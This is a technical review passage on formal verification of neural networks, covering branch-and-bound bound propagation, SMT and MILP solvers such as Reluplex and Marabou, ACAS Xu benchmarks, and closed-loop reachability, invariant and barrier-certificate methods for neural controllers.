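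A verifier can split the range of an input or split on a neuron, treating z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately. In the absolute-value network, these are the same split. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, as in ACAS Xu, but an image has thousands of pixels, so tools for image networks usually split on neurons. Splitting on a neuron makes its ReLU linear in each part. Once the verifier has split on every unstable neuron, the whole network is linear within each part and exact bounds are possible, so the method can be complete.

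The number of parts can double with each split, so 300 unstable neurons could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ parts. The method is therefore practical only if it can verify most parts after a few splits.

### How α,β-CROWN works

The tool α,β-CROWN combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved the main difficulty, which was that earlier bound-propagation methods could not make full use of the splits made by branching.

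In the half of the example where x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) equals x, so its smallest value is 0. But CROWN minimises over the original input region, from −1 to 1, so it gets a lower bound of −1. A linear-programming solver could include the constraint x ≥ 0 directly, but such solvers are slow and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs).

Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the constraint instead. Since x is not negative in this half, x − βx is at most x for any β ≥ 0, so the minimum of (1 − β)x over the original region is a valid lower bound. The bound is −1 when β = 0, −0.5 when β = 0.5, and 0, the exact answer, when β = 1. The tool has one β for each split neuron and improves the βs and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. Every allowed value of α or β gives a sound bound.

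Wang and colleagues proved that, with the best α and β, this method matches a linear-programming solver that uses the same neuron ranges. It can also do better than the solver by tightening those ranges during the search. If no input satisfies all the splits in a set, the bound can grow without limit. The tool detects this and discards that part, which it must be able to do to be complete.

The whole calculation consists of matrix operations, so a GPU can bound many parts of the problem at once. On a benchmark of 100 robustness properties for a network that classifies small colour photographs, the new method averaged 118 seconds and 208,000 branches per property, and ran out of time on 3 percent of the properties. An older branch-and-bound verifier based on linear programming averaged 2,368 seconds and about 1,000 branches, and ran out of time on 36 percent. The older tool's figures came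 from its own developers, so the hardware was not identical, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference in time, because the faster method also examined 200 times as many branches.

The choice of neuron to split also affects the running time. The 118-second result used a rule that picks a few promising neurons, computes a quick bound for each possible split, and chooses the split that improves the bound most. With a simpler rule that only estimates the improvement, the same bounding method needed 510,000 branches and 226 seconds.

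### Why the leading tools have become similar

Bounds that are quick to compute are inaccurate over a large region, but splitting the region into small parts makes them accurate. Splitting creates a huge number of parts, which a verifier can handle only if it can bound each one quickly.

The tools' developers reached this design from different directions, as their descriptions show in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. NeuralSAT adapts a search method from logic solvers but uses bounds on the network to rule out branches. CORA carries zonotopes through the network in batches on a GPU and splits both inputs and neurons. PyRAT also uses zonotopes and splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ones. nnenum started with star sets and later added bounds similar to CROWN's. LeCates and Wu note that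 the top two tools in two successive competitions both include α-CROWN.

GPU memory limits the design in practice. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that standard implementations keep the network's weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single GPU, and they adapt techniques from training large models to spread both across several.

### What "unknown" tells an engineer

Because an over-approximation can include impossible outputs, an "unknown" answer is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

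An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how often a true property can go unproved. They tested a network that reads handwritten digits on 200 images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. Plain CROWN proved robustness for only 2 images. The new method proved it for 141, in an average of 21 seconds each, so at least 139 of the 198 images that CROWN left undecided were in fact robust. For another 47 images, either the network misread the original or an attack program found a change that fooled it. The remaining 12 were still undecided.

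An engineer who gets an "unknown" result can search for a counterexample, allow more time for splitting, or try to prove the property over a smaller region. Until one of these succeeds, the engineer has no proof of safety and may have to fall back on a more cautious system, even if the network is safe.

### Better search and tighter relaxations

Much recent work tries to reach an answer with fewer splits. Ordinary branch and bound examines parts in the order it creates them. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues' method starts with the parts most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by how many splits produced each part and how badly its bound violates the property. On 690 problems, the method was up to 25 times faster than existing tools on handwritten digits and up to 80 times faster on small photographs. It helped most when the property was false. When a property is true, the verifier has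 to prove every part, so the order makes little difference.

Another approach removes more of the problem after each split. In 2025, the developers of α,β-CROWN added Clip-and-Verify, which cuts away the parts of a region that the bounds have already proved safe. Kaulen and colleagues include the developers' report that Clip-and-Verify more than halved the time taken to verify networks used to show that a control system is stable.

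A tighter relaxation could make splitting unnecessary. Bounding each ReLU with its own straight lines discards information about how neurons vary together, and no choice of lines fully recovers it. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, work with products of neuron values instead. In the example, call the two neurons a and b. Since they are never positive together, ab = 0, and this gives an exact proof:

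y² = (a + b)² = (a − b)² + 4ab = x² ≤ 1

Semidefinite relaxations treat products of neuron values as extra unknowns in a matrix and limit which matrices are allowed. When the neuron values are non-negative, their products must be too, but the standard relaxation does not require this of every product. Adding this condition gives a tighter bound. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues also rewrote the problem with far fewer unknowns so that it would be faster to solve.

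On random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, the new bound matched the exact answer in 95 percent of cases. As the networks grew wider and deeper, standard semidefinite bounds became looser, while the new bounds mostly stayed tight. But these were tiny networks with random weights, and it is unknown whether the bounds would stay this tight for large trained networks. The method also has to check that its solution is the best one, which still takes as much computation as the original problem.

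### Three studies from the review

Three studies in Newcomb and Ochoa's sample apply these ideas to harder cases: networks with memory, networks with very large outputs, and networks too big to analyse directly.

Choi and colleagues (2025) extended star sets to recurrent networks, which combine each new input with a hidden state from earlier inputs. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, Choi's team unrolls the network, copying the recurrent layer for each time step. At each step, they combine the set of possible inputs with the set of possible hidden states by taking the Minkowski sum, which is the set of all sums of one element from each. The unrolled network is much larger than the original, so a long sequence brings the same loss of accuracy as a deep network. They developed an exact and an approximate version. In an earlier paper on the same approach, *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks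 with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) reported that the exact method was 10 times faster than the best existing tools and the approximate method 100 to 5,000 times faster.

*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that label every pixel of an image, as a car's vision system might label road and pavement. In an example from the NNV tool's documentation (VeriVITAL, *Semantic Segmentation*), a 128 × 128 image with 11 possible labels produces 180,224 output values. Solving linear programs for so many neurons takes a long time, so Tran and colleagues' method lets the user choose what percentage of the programs to solve. For the remaining neurons, the verifier uses looser ranges that are faster to compute.

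They measured robustness as the percentage of pixels whose label provably stays the same, and also by the overlap between predicted and correct areas. Their test images each contained several handwritten digits. The relaxed method greatly reduced verification time for networks in which the ReLU layers accounted for most of the computation. Networks were also easier to verify when they had few ReLU layers and used average-pooling, which shrinks an image by averaging neighbouring values. A star set can represent averaging exactly because it is linear, but the common alternative, taking the maximum, has to be approximated. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) reports that reachability analysis still quickly becomes infeasible for large segmentation networks, and instead uses guarantees that hold only with a stated probability.

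In *DeepAbstract*, Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) simplified the network instead of the set of inputs. They ran sample inputs through a network and grouped neurons in the same layer that gave similar values. They kept one neuron from each group and gave it the group's combined outgoing weights. After verifying the smaller network, they widened its bounds to allow for the differences between the merged neurons, so that the proof would apply to the original network.

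They tested this on a digit-reading network with six layers of 300 neurons. Without merging, the verifier proved robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. After they removed 265 of the 1,800 neurons, it took 36 minutes, and the proof carried over to the original network for 195 images. The proof carried over for only 63 images with 325 neurons removed, and for none with 350 removed. The verifier could still prove robustness for 196 images on that smallest network, but the allowance for merging had become too large for those proofs to carry over.

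The argument for soundness also has a gap, because Ashok and colleagues measured the differences between neurons only at the sample inputs. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x) both return 0 at x = −1, so they would appear identical in a sample with only that input, although they differ at x = 1. A proof for the original network needs a bound on the difference that holds throughout the input region. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explicitly requires the verifier to prove that the property holds for the smaller network and, separately, that the smaller network over-approximates the original.

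## How do solvers decide a property exactly?

A verifier can write a network as a list of constraints and give it to a general-purpose solver, instead of passing a set of inputs through the network. Two categories in Newcomb and Ochoa's review, with 15 studies between them, are based mainly on this idea. They are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which comes from logic, and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which comes from optimisation.

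Both methods search for a counterexample. To prove that y ≤ 1.5, the solver looks for an input with y > 1.5. The constraints are "satisfiable" if such an input exists. If none does, they are "unsatisfiable", which proves the property.

### A network as a list of constraints

For the absolute-value network, the full query is:

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1

z₁ = x and z₂ = −x

h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

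y > 1.5

Here z is the input to a ReLU and h is its output. Everything except the ReLU line is linear, and the standard simplex method can quickly tell whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. Each ReLU complicates this by adding an "or", since it is either active (z ≥ 0 and h = z) or inactive (z ≤ 0 and h = 0).

In an SMT solver, a logic engine picks one side of each "or", and an arithmetic solver checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. If they don't, the engine tries another combination. With n ReLUs, there can be 2ⁿ combinations.

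Katz and colleagues tested ordinary solvers on two of the ACAS Xu networks, using eight simple queries that all had solutions and allowing four hours for each. Two well-known SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3, solved none of them, and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. They found from its logs that the three it solved were the ones where it could avoid splitting into cases. The new solver, Reluplex, solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

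### Reluplex repairs first and splits later

Reluplex extends the simplex method, which starts with a guess for every variable and adjusts the values that violate a constraint. Reluplex treats a ReLU's input z and output h as separate variables that may temporarily violate h = max(0, z). When they do, it changes one of them to satisfy the equation.

Katz and colleagues give a worked example with the same equations as the absolute-value network. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1.

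1. Every variable starts at 0. That makes y too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals h₁ + h₂, so the solver raises h₁ to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU is now wrong, because h₁ is 0.5 and z₁ is still 0. The solver raises z₁ to 0.5.
4. Since z₁ must equal x, x becomes 0.5.
5. Since z₂ must equal −x, z₂ becomes −0.5. The second ReLU needs no repair, because ReLU(−0.5) is 0.

Every constraint now holds, and the solver never had to choose a side for either ReLU.

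Repairs can repeat without reaching a solution, especially when none exists. The solver therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on a ReLU only when it has been repaired five times, a threshold that Katz and colleagues found by experiment. They prove that the procedure is sound and complete, although their program used rounded arithmetic.

The query y > 1.5 needs only one split. If the first ReLU is active, x is at least 0, so z₂ is at most 0 and the second ReLU must be inactive. This leaves y = x, which cannot exceed 1. The case where the first ReLU is inactive is symmetric, so the solver checks two cases instead of four.

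This saving matters much more in a large network. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs fixed all the others. They also traced each contradiction back to the choice that caused it. If the solver is eight splits deep and the contradiction comes from the fifth, it can abandon the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

### Marabou

Marabou began as a rewrite of Reluplex and has since replaced most of its parts. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current design. The solver still delays splitting, but by default it now adds up how badly the current guess violates all the ReLUs and searches for a guess that brings this total to zero, instead of repairing ReLUs one at a time. When it has to split, it picks the ReLU that affects the total most. At each new stage of the search, it also runs a CROWN-style bound calculation, which may fix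 more ReLUs as active or inactive.

Wu and colleagues compared this version of Marabou with an early one on 745 problems, using one processor core and a one-hour limit. The newer version was at least twice as fast on 428 problems and at least ten times as fast on 263. Typical peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. Marabou came second in the 2023 verification competition, solving 594 problems against 721 for α,β-CROWN, which had a GPU. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap was widest on large networks.

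Marabou can also produce a certificate for "proved" answers. In the case x ≥ 0 above, the certificate can be the equation y − x = 0. The query requires y > 1.5 and x ≤ 1, so y − x must be more than 0.5, and the equation cannot hold. A separate program can check this without any information about how the solver found the equation. It must also check that the cases cover every possibility. Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu problems. These certificates contained 1.46 million cases, and Marabou's checker confirmed more than 99.99 percent of them. A trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest.

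The logical form also allows properties that are hard to express as a set of inputs around one point. One project used Marabou to check whether users could get a job run earlier by misstating what it needs to a network that schedules jobs on shared computers. They could not for the vast majority of the job profiles examined, but Marabou found violations in others. Katz and colleagues put two copies of a network into one query to check whether any two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space, can give very different outputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and they managed it only for small networks.

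### Replacing the "or" with a switch

MILP handles the two sides of a ReLU with a variable d that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Four linear constraints then describe the ReLU exactly:

h ≥ z

h ≥ 0

h ≤ z − l(1 − d)

h ≤ u·d

The variable d is a switch, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. When d = 1, the third line becomes h ≤ z, which together with the first forces h = z. The second line then requires z ≥ 0. The fourth line becomes h ≤ u, which is true anyway. When d = 0, the second and fourth lines force h = 0, and the first then requires z ≤ 0. The third line becomes h ≤ z − l, which excludes nothing because z is never below l.

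The numbers l and u have to be true bounds. If they are too narrow, the constraints rule out some of the network's real behaviour, and a "proof" may be false. Bounds that are too wide still give the right answer, but the solver takes longer to reach it.

In the absolute-value network both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1, and there are four ways to set the two switches.

| d₁ | d₂ | What the constraints force | Possible x | Possible y |
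|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0 | 0 only | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 | 1 | h₁ = 0, h₂ = −x | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | h₁ = x, h₂ = −x | 0 only | 0 |

No setting lets y exceed 1, so y > 1.5 is impossible and the property y ≤ 1.5 is proved.

If the property is instead y ≤ 0.9, the solver looks for an input with y > 0.9. It finds one in the second row, where d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0, because x = 1 gives y = 1. Running the network confirms this, since ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1 + 0 = 1. The property is false, and x = 1 is a counterexample.

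An MILP solver rarely tries every setting of the switches. It first lets each switch d take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The four constraints then describe exactly the triangle that bound-based verifiers use to enclose a ReLU, so this step alone proves y ≤ 1.5. If the result is inconclusive, the solver fixes one switch at a time, which is branch and bound again. Tight values of l and u save time because a ReLU whose range does not include zero needs no switch.

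Today's tools combine the two approaches. In one mode, Marabou tightens the bounds itself and then passes an MILP problem to Gurobi. Wu and colleagues note that Gurobi and their own solver tend to do well on different problems. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN does something similar to Marabou for smaller networks.

### Networks that compute with integers

Small processors often run quantised networks, whose weights and intermediate values are integers of a few bits. After each weighted sum, the processor rescales the result, rounds it, and clips it to the allowed range. A proof about the original real-valued network may therefore not hold for the quantised one.

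Integer constraints suit this kind of arithmetic. Rounding a number z to the nearest integer q means that

q − 0.5 ≤ z < q + 0.5, with q an integer

If z = 1.6, the only q that fits is 2. Clipping has bends like those of a ReLU, so on–off switches can describe it too. The tool QVIP (2022) reduces the whole problem to integer linear constraints, and Mistry and colleagues (2022) use a mixed-integer encoding. The alternative, giving an SMT solver a logical variable for every bit, produces far more variables for the same network. Other researchers have added rounding and clipping to Marabou as separate constraint types. They had to enter the networks by hand because common machine-learning software could not save them in the standard format.

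A quantised network has a finite number of possible inputs, but usually too many to check one by one. If each pixel of a 784-pixel image can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10³⁷⁴ possible images.

The most extreme case is a binarised network, in which most weights are either +1 or −1. One benchmark in the 2025 competition has three such networks for reading road signs, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters each. It consists of 45 robustness questions, with a limit of eight minutes for each. Kaulen and colleagues list answers from only one tool, α,β-CROWN, which settled 43 of the questions. All 43 answers were counterexamples, so no tool proved that a network was robust around any of the test images.

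### Proving the property on a smaller network

The amount of computation depends heavily on the number of ReLUs, so it makes sense to try a smaller network first. This idea is older than neural-network verification. Urban and Miné describe how Microsoft used it, under the name counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, to check Windows device drivers. The tool builds a simplified model and tries to prove the property on it. If the proof fails, the tool uses the counterexample to add detail and tries again.

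Elboher and colleagues (2024) and the developers of CLEVEREST (2022) apply this loop to neural networks. The smaller network must never give a lower output than the original, so that an upper limit proved for one holds for the other. Take an input a between 0 and 1 and the network

y = ReLU(2a) + ReLU(a)

whose real maximum is 3. To merge the two neurons, keep the larger incoming weight and add the outgoing weights. This gives 2·ReLU(2a), which is never below y and has a maximum of 4. There are three ways things can go:

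- To prove y ≤ 5, the merged network is enough, because its output never exceeds 4.
- To disprove y ≤ 2, the solver may find a = 1, where the merged network gives 4. The original gives 3, which also breaks the limit, so the counterexample is real.
- To prove y ≤ 3.5, the solver may again find a = 1. This time the original's output of 3 is within the limit, so the counterexample is spurious. The verifier undoes the merge and proves the property on the original.

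Larger networks need extra steps. A neuron that lowers the output has to keep the smaller incoming weight instead of the larger one, and a neuron that both raises and lowers the output must first be split into copies.

This loop sometimes never ends for ordinary software, but it must end for a neural network because there are a limited number of merges to undo. At worst, the verifier undoes them all and has to check the original network after wasting time on the smaller ones. CLEVEREST tries to shorten the loop with adversarial attacks, which are quick searches for inputs that make a network fail.

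The time this saves depends on how far the network can shrink before its counterexamples no longer hold for the original network. The DeepAbstract experiment suggests that this limit can be easy to exceed, because its proofs stopped carrying over after only a little more merging.

Marabou uses the same loop for networks that use smooth curves, such as the sigmoid, in place of ReLUs. No finite set of straight lines matches a curve exactly, so Marabou starts by approximating it with a few. When the solver returns a spurious counterexample, Marabou adds lines that exclude it.

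### ACAS Xu in 2017 and 2025

Progress on exact verification is easiest to see in ACAS Xu, because researchers have been testing solvers on the same networks and properties since 2017. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers. A "weak" advisory means a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and a "strong" one means 3 degrees per second.

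Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, and their successful runs took about 244 hours in total. Nearly half of that time went on a single property, the requirement that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks in 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.

In later work, the same researchers checked the first four properties on all 45 networks, which brings the total to 186 problems. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem, and three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in 47. The table compares the six properties that apply to one network each. The 2025 times are for nnenum, one of the three tools, and include about a second of start-up.

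| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | nnenum, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5: advise "strong right" when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Proved in 5.4 hours | Proved in 1.9 seconds |
| 6: consistent advice in one region | Proved in 50 hours | Proved in 4.7 seconds |
| 7: no strong turn when vertical separation is large | Timed out | Violated, 32.7 seconds |
| 8: after "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when vertical separation is large | Violated, 11 hours | Violated, 1.2 seconds |
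| 9: consistent advice in one region | Proved in 28 hours | Proved in 2.9 seconds |
| 10: consistent advice in one region | Proved in 5.5 hours | Proved in 1.5 seconds |

Property 7, which Reluplex could not decide, is false because the network can advise a strong turn even when the aircraft are far apart vertically.

Better hardware explains some of the speedup, but most of it must come from better algorithms. nnenum was thousands of times faster on every property that both tools settled, and it ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. The speedup was measured on small networks with five inputs, and the properties are still open-loop.

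### Why some problems stay hard

No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, because a network can encode any logic puzzle. Katz and colleagues show this with a standard puzzle called 3-SAT. It consists of clauses such as "a or b or c", and the task is to find true or false values that satisfy all the clauses at once. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. One ReLU is enough for a clause:

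1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. "Not a" becomes 1 − a. The outputs for n clauses add up to n exactly when every clause holds. A few more ReLUs can force the inputs to be 0 or 1. For instance, when x is between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at those two values. The network can then output n exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows an algorithm that does.

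The 2025 competition included 100 puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables. Three tools solved them all. nnenum, which had solved every ACAS Xu problem, found solutions to 35 of the 50 solvable puzzles but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable. PyRAT found solutions to all 50 solvable puzzles but also proved only 9 unsolvable. A solver can find a solution early, but it has to rule out every case to prove that none exists.

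Trained networks are seldom this bad, and their total size is a poor guide to how hard they are. The number of unstable ReLUs matters more. A ReLU whose input always lies between 1 and 3 is stable and costs the solver nothing. But for those inputs it computes the same thing as

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

which has two unstable ReLUs. A competition benchmark called Relusplitter makes networks harder in this way, by destabilising neurons without changing what the network computes. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 78 percent of its problems and nnenum 11 percent. Some of the original networks process images and were difficult to begin with, so the extra ReLUs are not the only reason for the low scores.

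A larger input region also makes more ReLUs unstable. Katz and colleagues measured the effect on one ACAS Xu network by proving local robustness within five different distances of the same input.

| Largest change allowed in each input | Time to prove robustness |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | 22 minutes |
| 0.075 | 72 minutes |
| 0.1 | 4 hours |

The solver took about 2,400 times as long when the allowed change was ten times as large. Around another input, it needed 609 seconds to prove robustness at 0.025 but 24 seconds to find a counterexample at 0.05. Proofs tend to be slowest when a property is true by a small margin, because loose bounds cannot prove it and no counterexample exists to end the search early.

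## How is a whole control loop or learning agent checked?

An open-loop proof covers one decision at a time, and small permitted errors can add up over many decisions. For example, a verifier might prove that a steering network never shifts a car more than 2 centimetres off course in a tenth of a second. If the car starts in the middle of its lane with one metre to spare on each side, and all the errors go the same way, it leaves the lane after five seconds even though the property held at every step. Conversely, a network that occasionally gives a bad output may be safe in the loop because its next decisions correct the error. An engineer needs a model of the car to tell which will happen.

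### Collisions in the ACAS Xu loop

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) found that an aircraft can follow the ACAS Xu advisories and still collide. Bak and Tran studied the 45 prototype networks under favourable assumptions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that turns immediately and exactly as advised, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. It counts as a collision if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

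Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collision states into about 1.27 million small sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to find which of those positions would have produced the advisory that leads to the collision. They discarded the other positions and repeated the process until no positions remained or they reached a valid starting point.

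To keep the number of network runs finite, they added a step that rounds the networks' inputs, at first to the nearest 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The results therefore concern two versions of the system:

- **The original networks.** The search found collisions in the rounded system within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.
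- **The rounded system.** With finer rounding, they proved that it avoids every collision if the aircraft carrying it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and does not extend to the original networks.

In one of the collisions, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact, just as the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

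The safety proof checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

### Following the reachable set through time

Most closed-loop tools work forwards from a set of initial states. They bound the network's output for all of these states, using methods like those for isolated networks. They then use the equations of motion to compute every state the system could reach before the network's next decision, and repeat both steps from there. If none of the computed states is unsafe, the system is safe for the period covered.

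An analysis of a control loop can easily lose the connection between the state and the controller's response to it. Suppose a controller observes a position x and moves the system by a = −0.5x, so that each step halves the distance from zero. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. An analysis that keeps separate intervals for x and a, [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5], puts the next position in [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, its interval is about [−58, 58].

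Tools avoid this by expressing both the state and the action in terms of the starting state. One common form is the Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval that covers the approximation error. Tools can also split the starting set into smaller parts and analyse each one.

The ARCH workshop on verifying physical systems compares these tools every year on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives results on 12 benchmarks for CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results on the same benchmarks for all of these tools except NNV.

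| Benchmark | What the controller must do | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows suddenly | All four tools proved it |
| TORA, a cart on a spring | Stay within limits for 20 seconds, or reach a target within 5 | Proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle, a simple car model | Reach a target within 10 seconds | Three tools proved it |
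| VerticalCAS | Keep 100 feet of vertical separation for 10 seconds | Three cases proved, five violated |
| Single pendulum | Bring the angle within limits in half a second and keep it there | Three tools proved it; immrax found a violation in its own version |
| Double pendulum | Keep angles and speeds within limits for up to 1 second | Proved for one controller, violated for the other |
| Airplane | Keep sideways position and angles within limits for 2 seconds | Violated |
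| Attitude control | Keep a rotating body out of an unsafe set for 3 seconds | Three tools proved it; the report's table and text disagree about immrax |
| Quadrotor | Reach a set height and hold it, within 5 seconds | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it |
| Navigation | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 seconds | Proved for both controllers |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | Unsolved |
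| CartPole | Balance a pole on a cart and hold it nearly still | Proved only for a smaller starting set |

Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems barely changed from 2025. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach's time on one double-pendulum problem, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14. NNV solved 15 cases in 2025, according to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, but other tools solved all of those too.

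The two benchmarks without a full solution are difficult for different reasons. In the docking problem, the speed limit is a nonlinear function of position. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's reachable set grows until it is useless. In CartPole, the network makes 50 decisions a second, so a ten-second proof needs 500 rounds of approximation. CORA succeeded only when each of the four starting values was limited to 40 percent of its original range, which leaves less than 3 percent of the starting set.

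The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. The navigation benchmark has two controllers of the same size, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on whole sets of possible states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

The result also depends on how a tool models the loop. Most of the tools model the network as reading the state at fixed intervals and holding its command in between, as a digital controller would, whereas immrax models it as responding continuously. The single-pendulum controller meets its requirement under the fixed-interval model but fails under immrax's.

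VerticalCAS is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises climbs and descents. In the benchmark, an aircraft descends towards another one about 130 feet below it. The five violations are cases where the vertical separation fell below 100 feet within the first 10 seconds. The aircraft were still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally, so these violations are not collisions. The three proofs cover less than the original requirement, which allows the pilot to choose among several accelerations each second. The tools checked only the cases where the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

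### Sets that the loop never leaves

The cruise-control proof covers only five seconds. To prove safety for an unlimited time, a verifier can use an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that meets three conditions:

- It contains every starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in the set, one step of the loop leads to another state in the set.

The system starts in the set and no step can take it out, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

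The third condition is the hardest to prove because it involves both the network and the physics. General solvers are slow on large networks, and network verifiers often cannot express the equations of motion. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) uses both. A network verifier bounds the commands the network can give in one part of the set, and a solver then checks whether any command within those bounds could take the system out of the set. If so, the method splits that part into smaller boxes and tries again.

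The test used an object moving in a plane, where the network's output a changes the horizontal position x to x + 0.1a. The proposed invariant requires x to stay between 0.25 and 0.95, with a similar range for the vertical position. If the verifier can show only that a is at most 0.3 when x is between 0.9 and 0.95, the next x could be as high as 0.98, which is outside the set. Splitting this interval in half might let the verifier show that a is at most 0.2 in the left half (0.9 to 0.925) and at most −0.1 in the right half (0.925 to 0.95). The next x would then be at most 0.945 from the left half and 0.94 from the right, both within the upper limit of 0.95.

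Zhou and Tripakis compared their method with giving the whole problem to Z3, a general solver. For a network with two layers of 56 neurons, Z3 took 20 minutes and their method took 0.4 seconds. Z3 ran out of time after an hour on every larger network. Their method took no more than about five seconds on any of these, even with two layers of 1,024 neurons. It proved the invariant for eight of nine controllers and disproved it for the other. In a second version of the task, with random variation in the movement, it proved the invariant for all nine controllers.

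The disproof shows only that some state in the proposed set leads out of it. The object might never reach that state, or might still be in the safe region after leaving the set, and a different invariant might work. Zhou and Tripakis supplied the candidate set, and finding one is often the difficult part. The proof also does not establish that the object reaches its goal, because a controller that never moved the object would satisfy the invariant too.

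Newcomb and Ochoa describe how Genin and colleagues (2021) took a similar approach to a learned controller for vertical collision avoidance. Genin's team first used the physics to calculate which accelerations are safe in each state. They divided the critical states into cubes and, for each cube, chose limits that are safe throughout it. A solver then checked whether the network's command always stays within the limits for that cube.

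The braking car described earlier, which needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, shows how this turns a question about the whole loop into one about a single decision. If the car is travelling at that speed 45 metres from an obstacle and the controller decides every half second, it must brake now by at least 2.4 metres per second squared, or it will be too close to stop in time when it makes its next decision. The requirement on the network is then an ordinary open-loop property.

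The result for the aircraft is a map of which cubes are proved safe and which may be unsafe. Newcomb and Ochoa do not report what share of the cubes were proved safe, which an engineer would need to know to judge how much of the flight envelope the proof covers.

### Barrier certificates

Physical systems move continuously, and a barrier certificate applies the idea of an invariant to continuous motion. It is a function B of the state that is negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and decreasing over time whenever it equals zero. The system therefore cannot cross from negative to positive values. (Control barrier functions use a related condition to filter a controller's actions during operation.)

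Consider a cart that starts within 0.5 metres of a point and must stay within 1 metre of it. A network sets the cart's velocity, and a verifier has proved that the output is always within 0.1 of −x, where x is the cart's position. A suitable certificate is

B(x) = x² − 0.64

B is negative at every starting position and positive at every unsafe one. It equals zero at x = 0.8 and x = −0.8, where its rate of change is 2x times the velocity. This rate is at most −1.28 + 0.16 = −1.12, so B is decreasing at both points and the cart can never get past either one.

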